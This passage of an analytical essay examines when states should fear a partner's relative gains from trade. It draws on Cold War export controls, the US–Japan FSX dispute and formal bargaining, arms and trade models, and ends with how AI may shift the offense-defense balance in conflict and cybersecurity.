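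According to Mastanduno, the United States turned to economic sanctions against Japan toward the end of the 1930s, using the country's dependence on imported raw materials to weaken its ability to make war. The change suggests that governments that have tolerated a rival's gains for years may stop when a particular war looks close and they know which goods it will require.

States often keep trading with each other while they are at war. *Sleeping with the Enemy*, a statistical study of seven pairs of states since 1870, compared their trade before, during and after wars. In most cases war had no significant effect on trade, although it sometimes caused a temporary fall. Two states at war have shown that they consider force usable, so the cost of force cannot explain why they keep trading.

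*Trade in War*, a book on commerce between enemies, argues that a state at war has reason to ban goods that the enemy can quickly turn into military strength, but can allow goods whose benefits will arrive too late for the current war. It may even keep trading goods the enemy can use quickly if a ban would do lasting damage to its own revenue. This supports the part of Powell's argument that concerns conversion, but it shows that a government has to assess conversion separately for each product. A single figure for a country's gains from trade would not distinguish explosives from toys.

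### Export controls under nuclear deterrence

The Cold War tests the opposite case. By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and no territory was worth such a war. Scholars of the time argued, in Mastanduno's summary, that nuclear weapons let states protect themselves without constantly worrying about their relative economic position. Much the same conclusion follows from Powell's model. If they were right, the United States should have been willing to sell to the Soviet Union even on terms that favored the Soviets.

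American controls began before the nuclear stalemate and continued for decades after it arrived. In the late 1940s, after offers of loans failed to draw the Soviet Union into a postwar order, the United States imposed a comprehensive trade and financial embargo. From 1949 to 1994, the Western allies agreed on their restrictions through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The United States kept its own wider embargo even when its allies began opening trade with communist countries.

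Some of the later changes went in the direction the theory predicts. Congress replaced the export law in 1969 and again in 1979, each time directing the executive to loosen its national security controls. By the 1970s the nuclear balance looked robust, and a direct war between the superpowers seemed fairly unlikely. But Mastanduno attributes the new laws to the stronger foreign competition American industry was facing and to pressure from Congress on the government to put economic interests first.

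The lifting of the grain embargo in 1981 is easier to interpret. Relations with Moscow had worsened, and President Reagan had adopted a strategy of isolating and confronting the Soviet Union, but he gave way to domestic economic pressure and let the sales resume. Grain is of little direct use to an army, so a government worried about Soviet power could sell it more readily than advanced electronics. The decision is consistent with a concern about conversion, but farmers' incomes prompted it, not a change in the cost of war.

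The controls persisted throughout the later Cold War, even though war between the two sides would have been ruinous, and this counts against the simple version of Powell's argument. Defenders can reply that not every war would have been nuclear. The superpowers competed through local wars, and American soldiers faced Soviet weapons in Korea and Vietnam. A better Soviet radar or aircraft engine could do harm in such a war without any risk of mutual destruction. The relevant cost would then be that of a limited war, which was low enough for both sides to fight or sponsor several.

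This is a good argument for controls on military technology. The cost of war can depend on what states sell each other, since a technique for tracking submarines might one day have made a nuclear attack less dangerous for the side that had it. But the argument cannot justify an embargo that covered almost everything, because ordinary consumer goods would have given the Soviet army very little, and the West had ample time to respond to whatever they did contribute.

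Leaders may also have misjudged the cost of war or been unsure of it. This defense is convincing for the early Cold War, when nobody knew that deterrence would last. Mastanduno points out that the Cold War's stability became obvious only in retrospect. The defense is less convincing for the 1970s, when American officials considered a direct clash a remote possibility.

How much the United States gave up by restricting trade also matters. In the example of an uncertain future, B would lose 3 if A attacked, so a gain of 1 justified accepting up to a one-in-three chance of attack. If the deal had brought B only 0.1, with the same gap, B should have refused at any chance above one in thirty. The American economy produced about 45 percent of world output in the late 1940s and depended little on foreign trade, least of all on trade with the Soviet Union. The United States lost so little from an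 embargo that even a slight fear of war could have justified it. Western Europe and Japan had smaller economies and more to gain from eastern trade, and they moved to open it sooner, although Western Europe was closer to the Soviet army.

The embargo also had purposes unrelated to relative gains. The United States used it to show worried European governments that it was committed to the struggle, and some Americans regarded it as a moral duty. Mastanduno treats both as part of the embargo's role in the early Cold War. These motives probably explain the embargo's breadth better than fear of a Soviet attack does, but they explain little about the narrower technology controls that survived after the allies had opened trade. Current American controls on AI chips raise a similar question about how far nuclear deterrence makes it safe to ignore a rival's technical progress.

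### Japan as an ally and a competitor

American policy toward Japan is the hardest of the three cases to explain by the cost of force, because the policy changed while that cost stayed about the same. The United States had been Japan's ally and protector since the 1950s, and neither country could expect to gain from a war with the other. Under the simple version of the theory, the United States should have accepted unequal deals with Japan throughout.

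Mastanduno, who had examined the American response to Japan's industrial policy in his 1991 article *Do Relative Gains Matter?*, describes how the United States helped Japan's economy in the 1950s and 1960s. It tolerated high Japanese trade barriers and limits on American investment while opening its own market, and it pressed American firms to transfer technology that made their Japanese competitors more productive. American officials wanted a strong ally against the Soviet Union, so they treated Japan's gain as an addition to their own security.

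By the 1980s many Americans objected to the same imbalance. Borrus and Zysman (1991) warned in *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security* that relative economic decline and the loss of technological leadership would soon undermine American power. Yet Mastanduno's figures show most of the decline had happened much earlier. The American share of world output had fallen to about 25 percent by the late 1960s and stayed near that level through the late 1980s. But the perception of decline grew in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because of trade deficits and complaints from industries that were losing customers.

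The sharpest dispute was over the FSX, a fighter that the United States and Japan planned to develop together from the American F-16. *Japan Steps Up to a Stronger Defense*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, put the cost at more than $8.2 billion for at least 130 aircraft. The governments reached agreement in June 1988, but late opposition in the United States forced the new Bush administration to postpone its decision until March 10, 1989, just as Tokyo needed to start awarding contracts (Brooks and Dunn 1989, *A Cautious Green Light for the U.S.-Japan Fighter Deal*).

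The critics were complaining about relative gains in a broad sense. Michael Chinworth lists among the American grievances that Japan had used technology from American weapons to develop commercial products and replace imports. On this view, the alliance was helping Japan build industries that would later compete with American ones, so the United States might gain from each joint project and still face a stronger competitor.

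The State and Defense Departments had negotiated the agreement and wanted to keep it, but the Commerce Department and the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative forced them to reopen it and revise the terms. The agencies responsible for trade were the most alarmed, which suggests that they were worried about sales and jobs. If the main fear had been that Japan would one day turn its new technology against the United States, the Pentagon ought to have led the opposition.

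The outcome also looks more like a bargain than a refusal, since Washington went ahead with the aircraft instead of abandoning it to keep Japan from gaining. It risked a quarrel with an ally to get better terms for American industry, and a state that cared only about its own profits might have done the same. In *U.S. Political Pressure and Economic Liberalization in East Asia*, Ito makes a similar distinction among kinds of American pressure on Japan. Some measures limited Japanese exports and some sought gains for the United States alone, but others opened the Japanese market in ways that also benefited Japanese consumers. A government trying to hold Japan back would have had little reason to demand the last kind.

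Liberman argued that earlier studies had overstated concern about relative gains by not separating policies meant to protect a country's security from those meant to make it richer. His criticism fits the FSX dispute well, and it may fit the failed Tokyo Round codes. A defender of Powell could therefore say that the model was never meant to explain disputes over industrial profits. This defense is persuasive here because evidence about the agencies, independent of the result, points to commercial motives.

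Some of the remaining concern may come from something other than profit or fear. Yeung and Quek, in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, ran a survey experiment during the recent trade war between China and the United States. When both countries stood to gain from trade, people wanted their own country to gain more than its partner. Some respondents may have been thinking about security, since the two countries are also military rivals. But if voters simply dislike seeing another country do better, elected governments may act as though *k* were above zero even toward an ally, and no increase in the cost of war would reduce it to zero.

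## Later models: bargaining, arms and trade

The American quarrel with Japan was over terms, and a strong state can often get better terms without fighting. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski, who studied shifts of power between states, argued that a much stronger state need not fight, because the weaker state would be foolish to resist. The earlier example briefly included threats by a stronger state, and later models calculate how much that state can demand.

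### What a stronger state can demand

*Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) models two states bargaining over a territory. One state proposes a division, and the other accepts it, makes a counteroffer or attacks. Bargaining continues until they agree or fight. If they fight, the winner takes the whole territory, and each side bears its own cost of war whether it wins or loses.

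Let the whole territory be worth 1. A holds a share *q*, would win a war with probability *p*, and would pay *c* to fight. A can therefore expect *p* − *c* from war, and its threat to fight is credible only if

*p* − *c* > *q*

This version assumes that A values every piece of territory equally. Powell's general version also allows for a state that values each extra piece less the more it has.

Suppose A holds half the territory and war would cost it 0.2. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.65, it can expect 0.45 from war. That is less than the 0.5 it already has, so B can ignore its threats and keep its own half. If A's chance rises to 0.75, it can expect 0.55, and B has to give it another 0.05 of the territory to keep the peace. If war costs A only 0.1, a rise to 0.65 is enough to get the same concession.

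B offers exactly what A could expect from fighting, and A accepts. If A's chance of winning is 0.75 and war has a cost of 0.2 to B as well, B could expect only 0.05 from fighting, but it keeps 0.45 by conceding. A gets very little of what the two states save by avoiding war, because B only has to match what A could expect from fighting.

Bargaining of this kind makes unequal deals easier to accept. In the earlier example, a deal worth 3 to A and 1 to B raised A's chance of winning a region worth 10 from 0.5 to 0.7. If war costs 1.5, A can expect 5.5 from attacking, compared with the 5 it already holds. When A could only attack or stay at peace, B had to refuse the deal, because accepting would have left it with 2.5. If B can make an offer, it can give up territory worth 0.5 and keep territory worth 4.5. Its gain of 1 from the deal brings its total to 5.5, more than the 5 it gets by refusing.

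In general, B has to concede 2 − *c* in this example, so it gains from signing whenever war costs more than 1. Without bargaining, it would sign only if war cost at least 2. Between these two values, force is usable and A profits from its lead, but B still does better by signing. As the cost of war falls, the deal becomes less valuable to B before B refuses it.

This assumes that A will not demand more later. Powell kept the balance of power fixed during the bargaining, so gaining territory does not make a state stronger. If instead each unit of territory that A received added half a unit to its chance of winning, B would have to concede 0.1 rather than 0.05 to satisfy A. If each unit added a full unit or more, A would not be satisfied until it held 0.8 of the territory, which is what it could expect from a war it was certain to win. B would be left with 0.2, so it would have a strong reason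 to refuse the original deal.

### Uncertainty about the cost of war

In the version described so far, the states never fight, because B knows exactly how much A will accept. Powell then made each state unsure of the other's cost of fighting. A larger offer makes an attack less likely, but it leaves B with less if A would have settled for a smaller one. B often does best by accepting some risk of war.

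Suppose A holds half the territory and has a 0.75 chance of winning a war, and each state thinks the other's cost of war is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If war would cost B 0.8, B offers A a share of 0.65 and runs a 10 percent risk that A will attack. If war would cost B less than 0.5, B makes no concession and runs a 25 percent risk of attack. To an outsider who knows neither state's cost, the chance of war is about 19 percent.

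A smaller shift in strength can now lead to war too. When B knew that A's cost was 0.2, a rise in A's chance of winning to 0.65 made no difference. When costs are uncertain, the same rise produces about a 13 percent chance of war, because A's cost might be close to zero. If B could rule out any cost below 0.2, that risk would disappear. B's safety therefore depends on the lowest cost that A might plausibly face, and an estimate of the average could be badly misleading.

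Powell mainly addressed an old dispute about whether war is less likely when power is evenly balanced or when one state is much stronger. In his model, war is least likely when each state's share of the territory matches its strength. Two equally strong states are least likely to fight when each holds half the territory. If one has a two-thirds chance of winning, they are least likely to fight when it holds two-thirds of the territory.

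This suggests judging an unequal deal by whether it brings each state's strength closer to its share of the territory. A deal that favors A is dangerous if it makes A stronger while A's share stays the same. But if A is already stronger than its share reflects, a deal that favors B could make war less likely by bringing B's strength closer to what it holds. A state with Grieco's preferences would push for an equal division of the gains, which would miss this opportunity.

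### Arms and the gains from a deal

The bargaining model takes each state's strength as given. Powell (1993), in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, had already examined where strength comes from. In Powell's model, two states repeatedly each divide limited resources between arms and things they value for their own sake, and decide whether to attack. Powell set out conditions under which neither attacks, and identified the peaceful outcome that is best for both.

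He concluded that the problem of absolute and relative gains was "superfluous." This is consistent with his article of two years earlier, though it may sound like a retreat from it. A state in the model wants as much as possible left over after paying for its defense. If its rival grows richer, the state may have to spend more on arms, which leaves it with less. If B gains 1 from a deal but has to spend 0.4 of it to keep a richer A from attacking, B's true absolute gain is 0.6. That figure already reflects A's gain through B's larger arms bill, so subtracting a further penalty for the gap between their gains would count A's gain twice.

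Morrow's argument that B can spend part of its gains on defense relies on the same accounting. It turns a dispute about what states want into a measurable question of how much more B must spend on arms when A gets richer.

### Fearon's war constraint

Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, identified a further reason for states to arm. In his model, arms deter attacks and help to take territory, but they also affect how states settle a set of disputed issues. The states can cooperate by limiting their arms, but the *war constraint* requires them to keep enough arms that neither would gain by suddenly arming and attacking.

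Each state has resources worth 1 a year. The other quantities are:

- *â*, the part of its resources that each state spends on arms in peacetime
- *a*, what a state spends on arms in the year it attacks
- *γ* (gamma), the yearly value of the disputed issues, which the two states share equally at peace and the winner of a war takes entirely
- *μ* (mu), what a conqueror can extract each year from the loser's territory
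- *c*, the cost of war, which here is a yearly loss to the winner, since the loser has nothing left
- *δ* (delta), the value today of one unit of payoff next year, which the earlier discussion of repeated dealing called *w*
- *m*, the offense-defense balance, with higher values favoring the attacker
- *p*(*a*, *â*), the attacker's chance of winning

Suppose that neither state has any arms. At peace, each has its own resources and half the value of the disputed issues, or 1 + *γ*/2 a year. If one of them buys even a tiny force and attacks, it is certain to win. In the first year it has almost 1 + *γ* − *c*, and from the second year on it also collects *μ*. Averaged over time, with less weight on later years, this comes to 1 + *γ* − *c* + *δμ*. Peace is at least as good if

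*c* ≥ *δμ* + *γ*/2

Both states can disarm completely only if war costs this much. If *γ* = 0.8, *μ* = 0.2 and the states are so patient that *δ* is close to 1, war must cost at least 0.6 a year. The disputed issues account for 0.4 of this and conquered territory for 0.2. A state might therefore attack mainly to stop sharing the disputed issues with a rival, even if it had little use for the rival's land.

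If war costs less than that, the states need arms to deter each other. A patient attacker will put all its resources into arms for one year, because a single year's sacrifice matters little compared with everything that follows. The victim has no time to respond. Peace then requires

1 − *â* + *γ*/2 ≥ *p*(1, *â*)(*γ* − *c* + 1 + *μ*)

The left side is what each state has at peace after paying for its arms. The right side is the attacker's chance of winning multiplied by what the winner has each year. That chance is

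*p* = *a*/(*a* + *â*/*m*)

Each unit of the defender's arms counts as much as four of the attacker's when *m* is 0.25, and as much as one when *m* is 1. The table gives the lowest level of arms that keeps the peace for several values of *m* and *c*, with *γ* and *μ* as before.

| Offense-defense balance (*m*) | Cost of war (*c*) | Lowest safe arms level | What each state has at peace |
|---|---|---|---|
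| 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.095 | 1.305 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.045 | 1.355 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | none | no stable peace |

To check the second row, suppose each state spends 0.095 on arms. An attacker that spends 1 wins with probability 0.725, and a winner has 1.8 a year, so the attack is worth about 1.305, the same as peace. Although the attacker spends more than ten times as much as its victim, it has a 27.5% chance of losing everything.

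A fall in the cost of war has a modest effect when defenders have a large advantage. If *m* is 0.25 and *c* drops from 0.6 to 0.2, each state has to spend just under a tenth of its resources on arms. The states can keep the peace even if winning a war costs nothing, because an attacker still risks losing what it already has.

The offense-defense balance matters more in this example. With *c* at 0.2, doubling *m* from 0.25 to 0.5 raises the necessary spending from 0.095 to 0.40. If *m* rises above 0.5, no level of arms will keep the peace.

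More arms cannot always solve the problem, because they also make peace less attractive. With *m* at 1 and *c* at 0.2, an attack on an unarmed neighbor brings 1.8, while peace brings 1.4. If both states spend 0.2 on arms, an attack brings 1.5 and peace 1.2. If both spend 0.6, an attack brings about 1.13 and peace only 0.8. Arming makes an attack less profitable, but paying for arms also leaves the potential attacker with less to lose. Fearon describes this as a feedback loop. Unlike the usual account of the security dilemma, it does not depend on uncertainty about whether the other side wants more territory.

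A higher cost of war can break the loop. With *m* still at 1, peace becomes possible once *c* reaches 0.56, with each state spending 0.2 on arms. At 0.6 they can disarm completely, but at 0.55 they cannot keep the peace at any level of arms. How much a given fall in the cost of war matters therefore depends heavily on the offense-defense balance. (A stronger offense is not always worse, however: Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extends Fearon's model to argue that it can sometimes lead to better outcomes.)

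### Richer rivals and better-armed rivals

The table treats the two states as identical, but an unequal deal would make them different. Applying the same condition to each state separately shows how much B could lose from A's gain. This example starts from the second row, where both states spend 0.095 on arms, and assumes that a deal raises A's yearly resources from 1 to 1.2 while all other conditions stay the same.

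A could now put 1.2 into a surprise attack, but it would also lose 1.2 if the attack failed, so it is not much more tempted to attack than before. B has to raise its arms spending from about 0.095 to 0.099. A deal that brought B only 0.01 a year would more than cover the increase, even though A would gain twenty times as much.

Now suppose the deal leaves A's wealth unchanged but gives it a technique that makes its attacks more effective, so that *m* is 0.4 for A's attacks and still 0.25 for B's. B then has to spend about 0.16 on arms. This is an increase of roughly 0.064, about fifteen times the increase in the first case. The increase is larger because A has gained no wealth that it could lose in a war, and each unit of B's arms now protects B less well.

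The numbers are arbitrary, but the difference between the two cases probably does not depend on them. General prosperity gives a rival more to spend on war but also more to lose from it, while a better weapon only makes attacking easier. This supports Morrow's optimism about ordinary trade. It also helps explain why Western governments gave up most of their embargo on the Soviet bloc but kept their controls on military technology.

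### Why strength matters when conquest does not pay

If war costs more than the threshold for disarmament, neither state can profit from conquering the other, but arms may still affect how they settle disputed issues. For example, a navy that could never support an invasion can escort fishing boats into contested waters, and a government can send weapons to its preferred side in a neighbor's civil war.

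Suppose that each state's share of the disputed issues equals its share of the total arms. With *γ* at 0.8, each state will spend 0.2 on arms. At that level, an extra unit of spending would gain a state exactly one more unit's worth of the issues, so neither wants to spend more or less. They still divide the issues equally, but each has 1.2 a year instead of the 1.4 it would have if neither had armed.

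The states could agree to disarm and threaten to return to spending 0.2 if either cheats. A state that buys a tiny force while the other is unarmed gets all the issues for one year, which is worth an extra 0.4, but it then loses 0.2 in every later year. The agreement holds if the states value each year at least two-thirds as much as the year before. So the shadow of the future can prevent this kind of cheating, as Axelrod and Keohane argued.

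The threat of retaliation cannot prevent a surprise attack in the same way, because a conquered state cannot retaliate later, so the war constraint limits how far the states can cooperate. With *m* at 0.25 and *c* at 0.2, they can reduce their arms from 0.2 to 0.095 but no further. With *m* at 0.4, they cannot reduce them at all, since 0.2 is already the lowest safe level. A high cost of war gives the states more room to disarm, even when nobody is planning a war.

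But a partner's gains can still harm a state when the cost of war is high. Let *c* be 1, so that even a state certain of victory would end up with only 1 a year, less than it has at peace. Suppose a deal gives A a technology that doubles the effect of its arms on the disputed issues. If the states compete, each spends about 0.18, and A gets two-thirds of the issues. A then has 1.36 a year and B has 1.09, compared with 1.2 each before the deal. B loses about 0.11 a year, so it should refuse the deal if its direct gain is only 0.1.

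B also has reason to worry if the two states have agreed to disarm, because A would now do fairly well if the agreement broke down. A would keep the agreement only if it valued next year at least nine-tenths as much as this year, up from two-thirds. It might also threaten a breakdown to demand more than half of the issues. Grieco feared this sort of pressure from a partner that had pulled ahead, and in Fearon's model the pressure has a military basis.

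This weakens the claim that concern about relative gains disappears when war costs too much. Powell's 1991 argument still works if the cost of force means the cost of the force a state would actually use in a given dispute. An invasion may be too costly when a blockade or the seizure of a small island is not. A very high cost of conquest removes the fear of conquest, but some concern about relative gains will remain as long as the states have disputes that arms can influence.

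How much remains depends mainly on *γ*. If the disputed issues were worth a tenth as much, B would lose only about 0.011 a year from A's new technology, and would accept a deal that brought it 0.1. This fits the difference between American policy toward the Soviet Union and toward Japan. The Soviet Union backed the other side in several local wars, while the United States had few disputes with Japan that the balance of arms could affect.

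As with Grieco's *k*, a fair test would need an estimate of *γ* from other evidence, such as how often the two states had confronted each other militarily or backed opposite sides in someone else's war.

### Trade before a possible war

In Fearon's model, the states decide whether there will be a war. In *Prudence versus predation and the gains from trade*, Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022) assumed instead that two countries are at peace now and that a conflict will break out later with some known probability, whatever the countries do. The paper examines when one country would refuse to trade in the meantime.

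Each country divides its present income among consumption, saving and arms. Saving produces resources for the future. If conflict comes, arms determine how the countries divide those resources, including what the other side has saved. The larger country saves more and spends more on arms in total. But the smaller one has less of its own to lose and more to win from its rival, so it saves a smaller share of its income and spends a larger share on arms. This makes it more powerful than its size would suggest.

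Trade raises the current income of both countries. But the smaller one gains more in proportion to its size and spends a larger share of its gain on arms. If the two are unequal enough to begin with, the larger country does better by refusing to trade. In numerical examples, it usually refuses over a wider range of sizes when conflict is more likely. If the difference in size is small enough, both countries prefer to trade despite the danger.

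A simplified example shows why the larger country might refuse to trade. Suppose that in a conflict the two countries would divide their combined savings of 60 in proportion to their arms. The larger country has 10 in arms and the smaller has 5, so the smaller would get a third. Trade brings the larger country 1 but lets the smaller one raise its arms to 6. The smaller country's share would then rise to 37.5 percent, so the larger country would get 2.5 less in a conflict. The larger country should refuse to trade if it thinks the chance of conflict is above 40 percent.

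Morrow would suggest that the larger country spend some of its gain from trade on arms to offset the smaller country's arming. But if the chance of conflict is 50 percent, the first unit it spends would bring only about 0.7 units in expected savings, so neither arming nor trading is worthwhile. Morrow's reply fails here because the larger country gains so little from trade and the smaller country spends so much of its gain on arms.

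Garfinkel and colleagues compared this logic with the rivalries before the two world wars, without claiming that the cases prove their model. In 1912, Britain began explicit preparations for a possible war with Germany, but it kept trading with Germany, which was its second-largest export market and supplied sheet metal to British shipyards. The United States had much less to lose by restricting trade with Japan, which imported 90 percent of its petroleum between 1937 and 1940. This supports the view that a threat leads to trade restrictions mainly where the state imposing them would lose little by doing so.

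Because the model treats the probability of conflict as fixed, it cannot show whether the larger country could deter an attack or whether refusing to trade would provoke one. Like the earlier example in which the cost of war falls, it does show that a state may have good reason to refuse a profitable deal in peacetime.

### Trade as part of the cost of war

Trade can also give states more to lose from war, since fighting usually interrupts it. Suppose that in the earlier example the deal brings A 3 now and would bring another 3 later if peace lasts. With a 0.7 chance of winning, A could expect at most 7 from attacking, even if the war cost nothing. Peace would give A its half of the region, worth 5, plus the later 3, for a total of 8, so A would not attack. A's large gain makes B safer here, because A would lose the later part of it by fighting.

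Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025) measured this effect for the United States and China in *The Fragmentation Paradox*. They define a country's *opportunity cost of war* as the percentage difference between its consumption at peace and at war. To estimate it, they used data on trade between 1995 and 2020, including trade in parts and materials, and calculated the effect of a conventional war that cut output by about 13 percent in each country and disrupted trade.

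They combined these estimates with a model of diplomacy in which two leaders try to settle a dispute. Each leader has some private knowledge of how costly war would be and announces a cost. The leader who announces the higher cost makes a concession to the other. Both are tempted to announce a low cost to get better terms, but if the two announced costs together are too low, the talks fail and the countries go to war.

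In this model, the expected concession is half the difference between the two countries' opportunity costs, and the country with more to lose makes it. The chance of a peaceful settlement rises with the sum of the two costs. If the talks fail, both countries suffer, but usually less than the estimates would suggest, because leaders are most likely to fight when they privately expect a war to hurt them little.

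By these estimates, a war with China would have reduced American consumption by as much as 14.4 percent in 2014, the peak year. As Americans came to depend more on Chinese goods, both countries had more to lose from war, and the United States had a weaker position in disputes. In the mid-1990s, China would have had to make concessions worth about 0.2 percent of American consumption to keep the peace, but this American advantage had disappeared by 2015.

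These figures are a new reason to worry about who depends more on trade. In Powell's argument, B fears that A will gain more and turn the difference into strength. In Mayer and colleagues' model, the country that gains more from trade has to concede more because it has more to lose if trade stops. An unequal deal could therefore make A stronger militarily but also weaken its bargaining position by making it more dependent on trade. Which effect is larger probably depends on how easily A can use its gains for military purposes and whether it could replace B as a trading partner.

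The United States could try to improve its bargaining position by reducing trade with China, for instance through tariffs. Suppose war would cost each country 14.4 percent of its consumption, which is just enough to make a peaceful settlement certain. Tariffs then reduce the American cost to 14.0 percent and the Chinese cost to 14.2 percent. China now has more to lose than the United States, so it makes a concession worth 0.1 percent of consumption. But in the model, the chance that a dispute will lead to war rises from zero to about 4 percent. A war would cost the United States about 3.3 percent on average, so the added risk outweighs the better terms.

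Mayer and colleagues call this the fragmentation paradox, because a country that reduces its dependence on a rival may also make war more likely. They calculate that an American tariff of 13 percent on Chinese goods would maximize consumption if war were not a concern. Allowing for the risk of war lowers the best tariff to 8 percent if disputes would almost always end peacefully. It returns to 13 percent only once the chance of settling a dispute peacefully falls below 60 percent.

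These results depend heavily on what the authors assume about war. Of the 14.4 percent that the United States stood to lose in 2014, only about 1.3 points came from its trade ties, and most of the rest came from the assumed damage to output. The authors had no direct way to measure how much leaders hide from each other, so they chose a value that made a peaceful settlement certain in 2018 and then tried less optimistic ones. The 1.3 points may also be too high if countries often keep trading during their wars, as *Sleeping with the Enemy* found.

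The main version of the model also leaves out conversion, since neither country can use its gains from trade to buy a better chance of winning. In an extension with military forces of fixed size, the stronger country gets larger concessions in peace, much as in Powell's bargaining model, but the chance of war does not change. The estimates therefore measure how trade makes a war between the United States and China more costly and which country has more to lose, but not how much stronger either becomes by trading.

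## AI and the balance between attack and defense

In the formula Fearon used for an attacker's chance of winning, only the ratio between the two sides' arms matters. An attacker with 2 units against 1 has the same chance as an attacker with 200 against 100. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) drops this assumption. In its models, as both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later. This matters for AI because software is easy to copy, so AI could let both sides find many more software flaws, or operate many more weapons, even if each flaw or weapon worked as it does now.

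Garfinkel and Dafoe model a conflict with a *contest success function*, a formula that gives the attacker's expected success based on how much the attacker and the defender each invest. Depending on the conflict, success might be measured by the size of the force that gets through a defensive line or the number of secret ways into a computer system.

### Why growing forces help the attacker first

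In their model of an invasion, the defender has to guard several points along a border. It does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker concentrates on a few points. The defenders fight from behind cover, so the attacker loses more than one unit for each unit it overcomes. There is also a limit to how large a force can usefully fight at one point. Let *xᵢ* be the attacker's force at point *i*, *yᵢ* the defender's force there, and *r* the number of units the attacker loses for each defending unit. The force that breaks through is then

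*S* = Σ max(0, *xᵢ* − *r yᵢ*)

where Σ means adding up the results for all the points.

Suppose there are 10 points, *r* is 2, and each side can use at most 1 unit at any point. If each side has 1 unit in total, the defender has 0.1 at each point. The attacker sends its whole force to one point, loses 0.2, and gets 0.8 through. If each side has 5 units, the defender has 0.5 at each point. The attacker would lose 1 unit at any point it attacked, which is the most it can send there, so nothing gets through. The last column of the table gives the attacking force needed to get 1 unit through when the defender has the force shown in the first column.

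| Force on each side | Defenders at each point | Force that breaks through | Attacking force needed to get 1 unit through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | impossible |

When armies are small, the defender's line is thin and an attacker can break through by surprise. If both armies grow, the breakthrough at first only gets larger. But the border has a fixed length, so the defender can eventually hold all of it in strength. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line fortifications, which France did not extend along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. The German army exploited this gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the French would have done better if France and Germany had both spent twice as much.

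Their second model concerns *zero days*, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users do not. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *x*. The defender finds *y* and fixes them. If the two searches are independent, the defender has also found any given flaw with probability *y*/*N*, so the attacker can expect to have

*S* = *x*(1 − *y*/*N*)

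zero days. With 100 flaws in the system, the attacker has 9 zero days if each side finds 10 flaws, 25 if each finds 50, and 9 again if each finds 90. If both sides find all 100, it has none.

The model helps settle an older argument about whether defenders should look for flaws. Eric Rescorla had argued that attackers would probably never have found the flaws that defenders find, so the search does little good. That is roughly right when each side finds 10 flaws, because the defender's work removes only one of the attacker's zero days, but when each side finds 90, it removes 81.

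Two assumptions in this model matter for AI. The first is that attackers and defenders who use similar tools tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender at every level of effort. The second is that programmers keep adding new flaws, so the defender can find nearly all of them only by working faster than new ones appear.

More investment ends up favoring the defender only if the defender can cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could do this against missiles. If the ship fires two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles get past on average. That is 2.5 missiles if the attacker fires 10, and 25 if it fires 100. The ship cannot solve this by firing many more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

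### Why a balance in the middle may be worst

Garfinkel and Dafoe did not say whether a shift toward attack would leave states worse off. To find out, Trager, Daniel Bressler and Allan Dafoe extended Fearon's model to cover what happens when peace fails. They measured the two states' combined welfare, meaning the present value of everything they receive after paying for arms and war. As the balance moves from strongly favoring defense to strongly favoring attack, welfare first falls and then rises.

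Welfare falls on the left side of the U-shaped curve because states need more arms to deter each other as *m*, the offense-defense balance, rises. Once *m* is high enough, no amount of arms can keep the peace, as in Fearon's model.

After that point, a stronger offense makes the resulting war less costly, for two reasons. One is that both sides spend less on arms, because extra arms make less difference to who wins. Suppose an attacker has 20 percent more arms than its victim. If *m* is 1, so that attack and defense are evenly matched, the extra arms raise the attacker's chance of winning from 50 percent to 54.5 percent. If *m* is 9, they raise it only from 90 percent to 91.5 percent.

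The other reason is that wars are shorter when *m* is higher. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe treat a war as a series of operations. Each ends in stalemate with probability 1/(*m* + 1), and a stalemate leads to another operation. The expected number of operations is five when *m* is 0.25, two when it is 1, and 1.25 when it is 4. Once the war is over, the winner has no rival left and can stop paying for arms. Welfare is therefore lowest at intermediate values of *m*, where states must arm heavily to keep the peace and fight long wars if they fail.

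This part of the model links *c* and *m*, which Fearon kept separate. If each operation adds 0.2 to the yearly cost of war, then raising *m* from 0.25 to 1 lowers *c* from 1 to 0.4. In the earlier example, a cost of 1 was more than enough for both states to disarm completely. With a cost of 0.4 and *m* at 1, they could not keep the peace at any level of arms. So a technology that helps attackers could also make force usable by shortening wars.

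The right side of the U should not reassure a government worried about a stronger rival, because it adds the winner's welfare to that of a loser that no longer exists. A government that dislikes risk would be unlikely to accept that gamble. The paper also cautions that states do best when defense has a large advantage, and that joining together voluntarily is better than conquest. Leaders have often expected a quick victory and got a long war, as Japan did in China in 1937 and Iraq did in Iran in 1980. The model also treats the balance between attack and defense as fixed, although armies adapt. The Soviet army lost about four million soldiers in the second half of 1941, but by 1943 it had learned to stop German armor with defenses several layers deep. None of the argument applies if war costs so much that even certain victory is not worth it, and the paper suggests that nuclear weapons may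 have put many countries in that position.

A lead in arms matters most when neither attack nor defense has a large advantage. When offense is very strong, who strikes first matters more than who has more arms, so a state should worry less about its partner's extra income from an unequal deal and more about a surprise attack.

### What AI has done to cyber attack and defense

Cyber operations provide the best evidence so far on how AI changes a contest between attack and defense. Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025.

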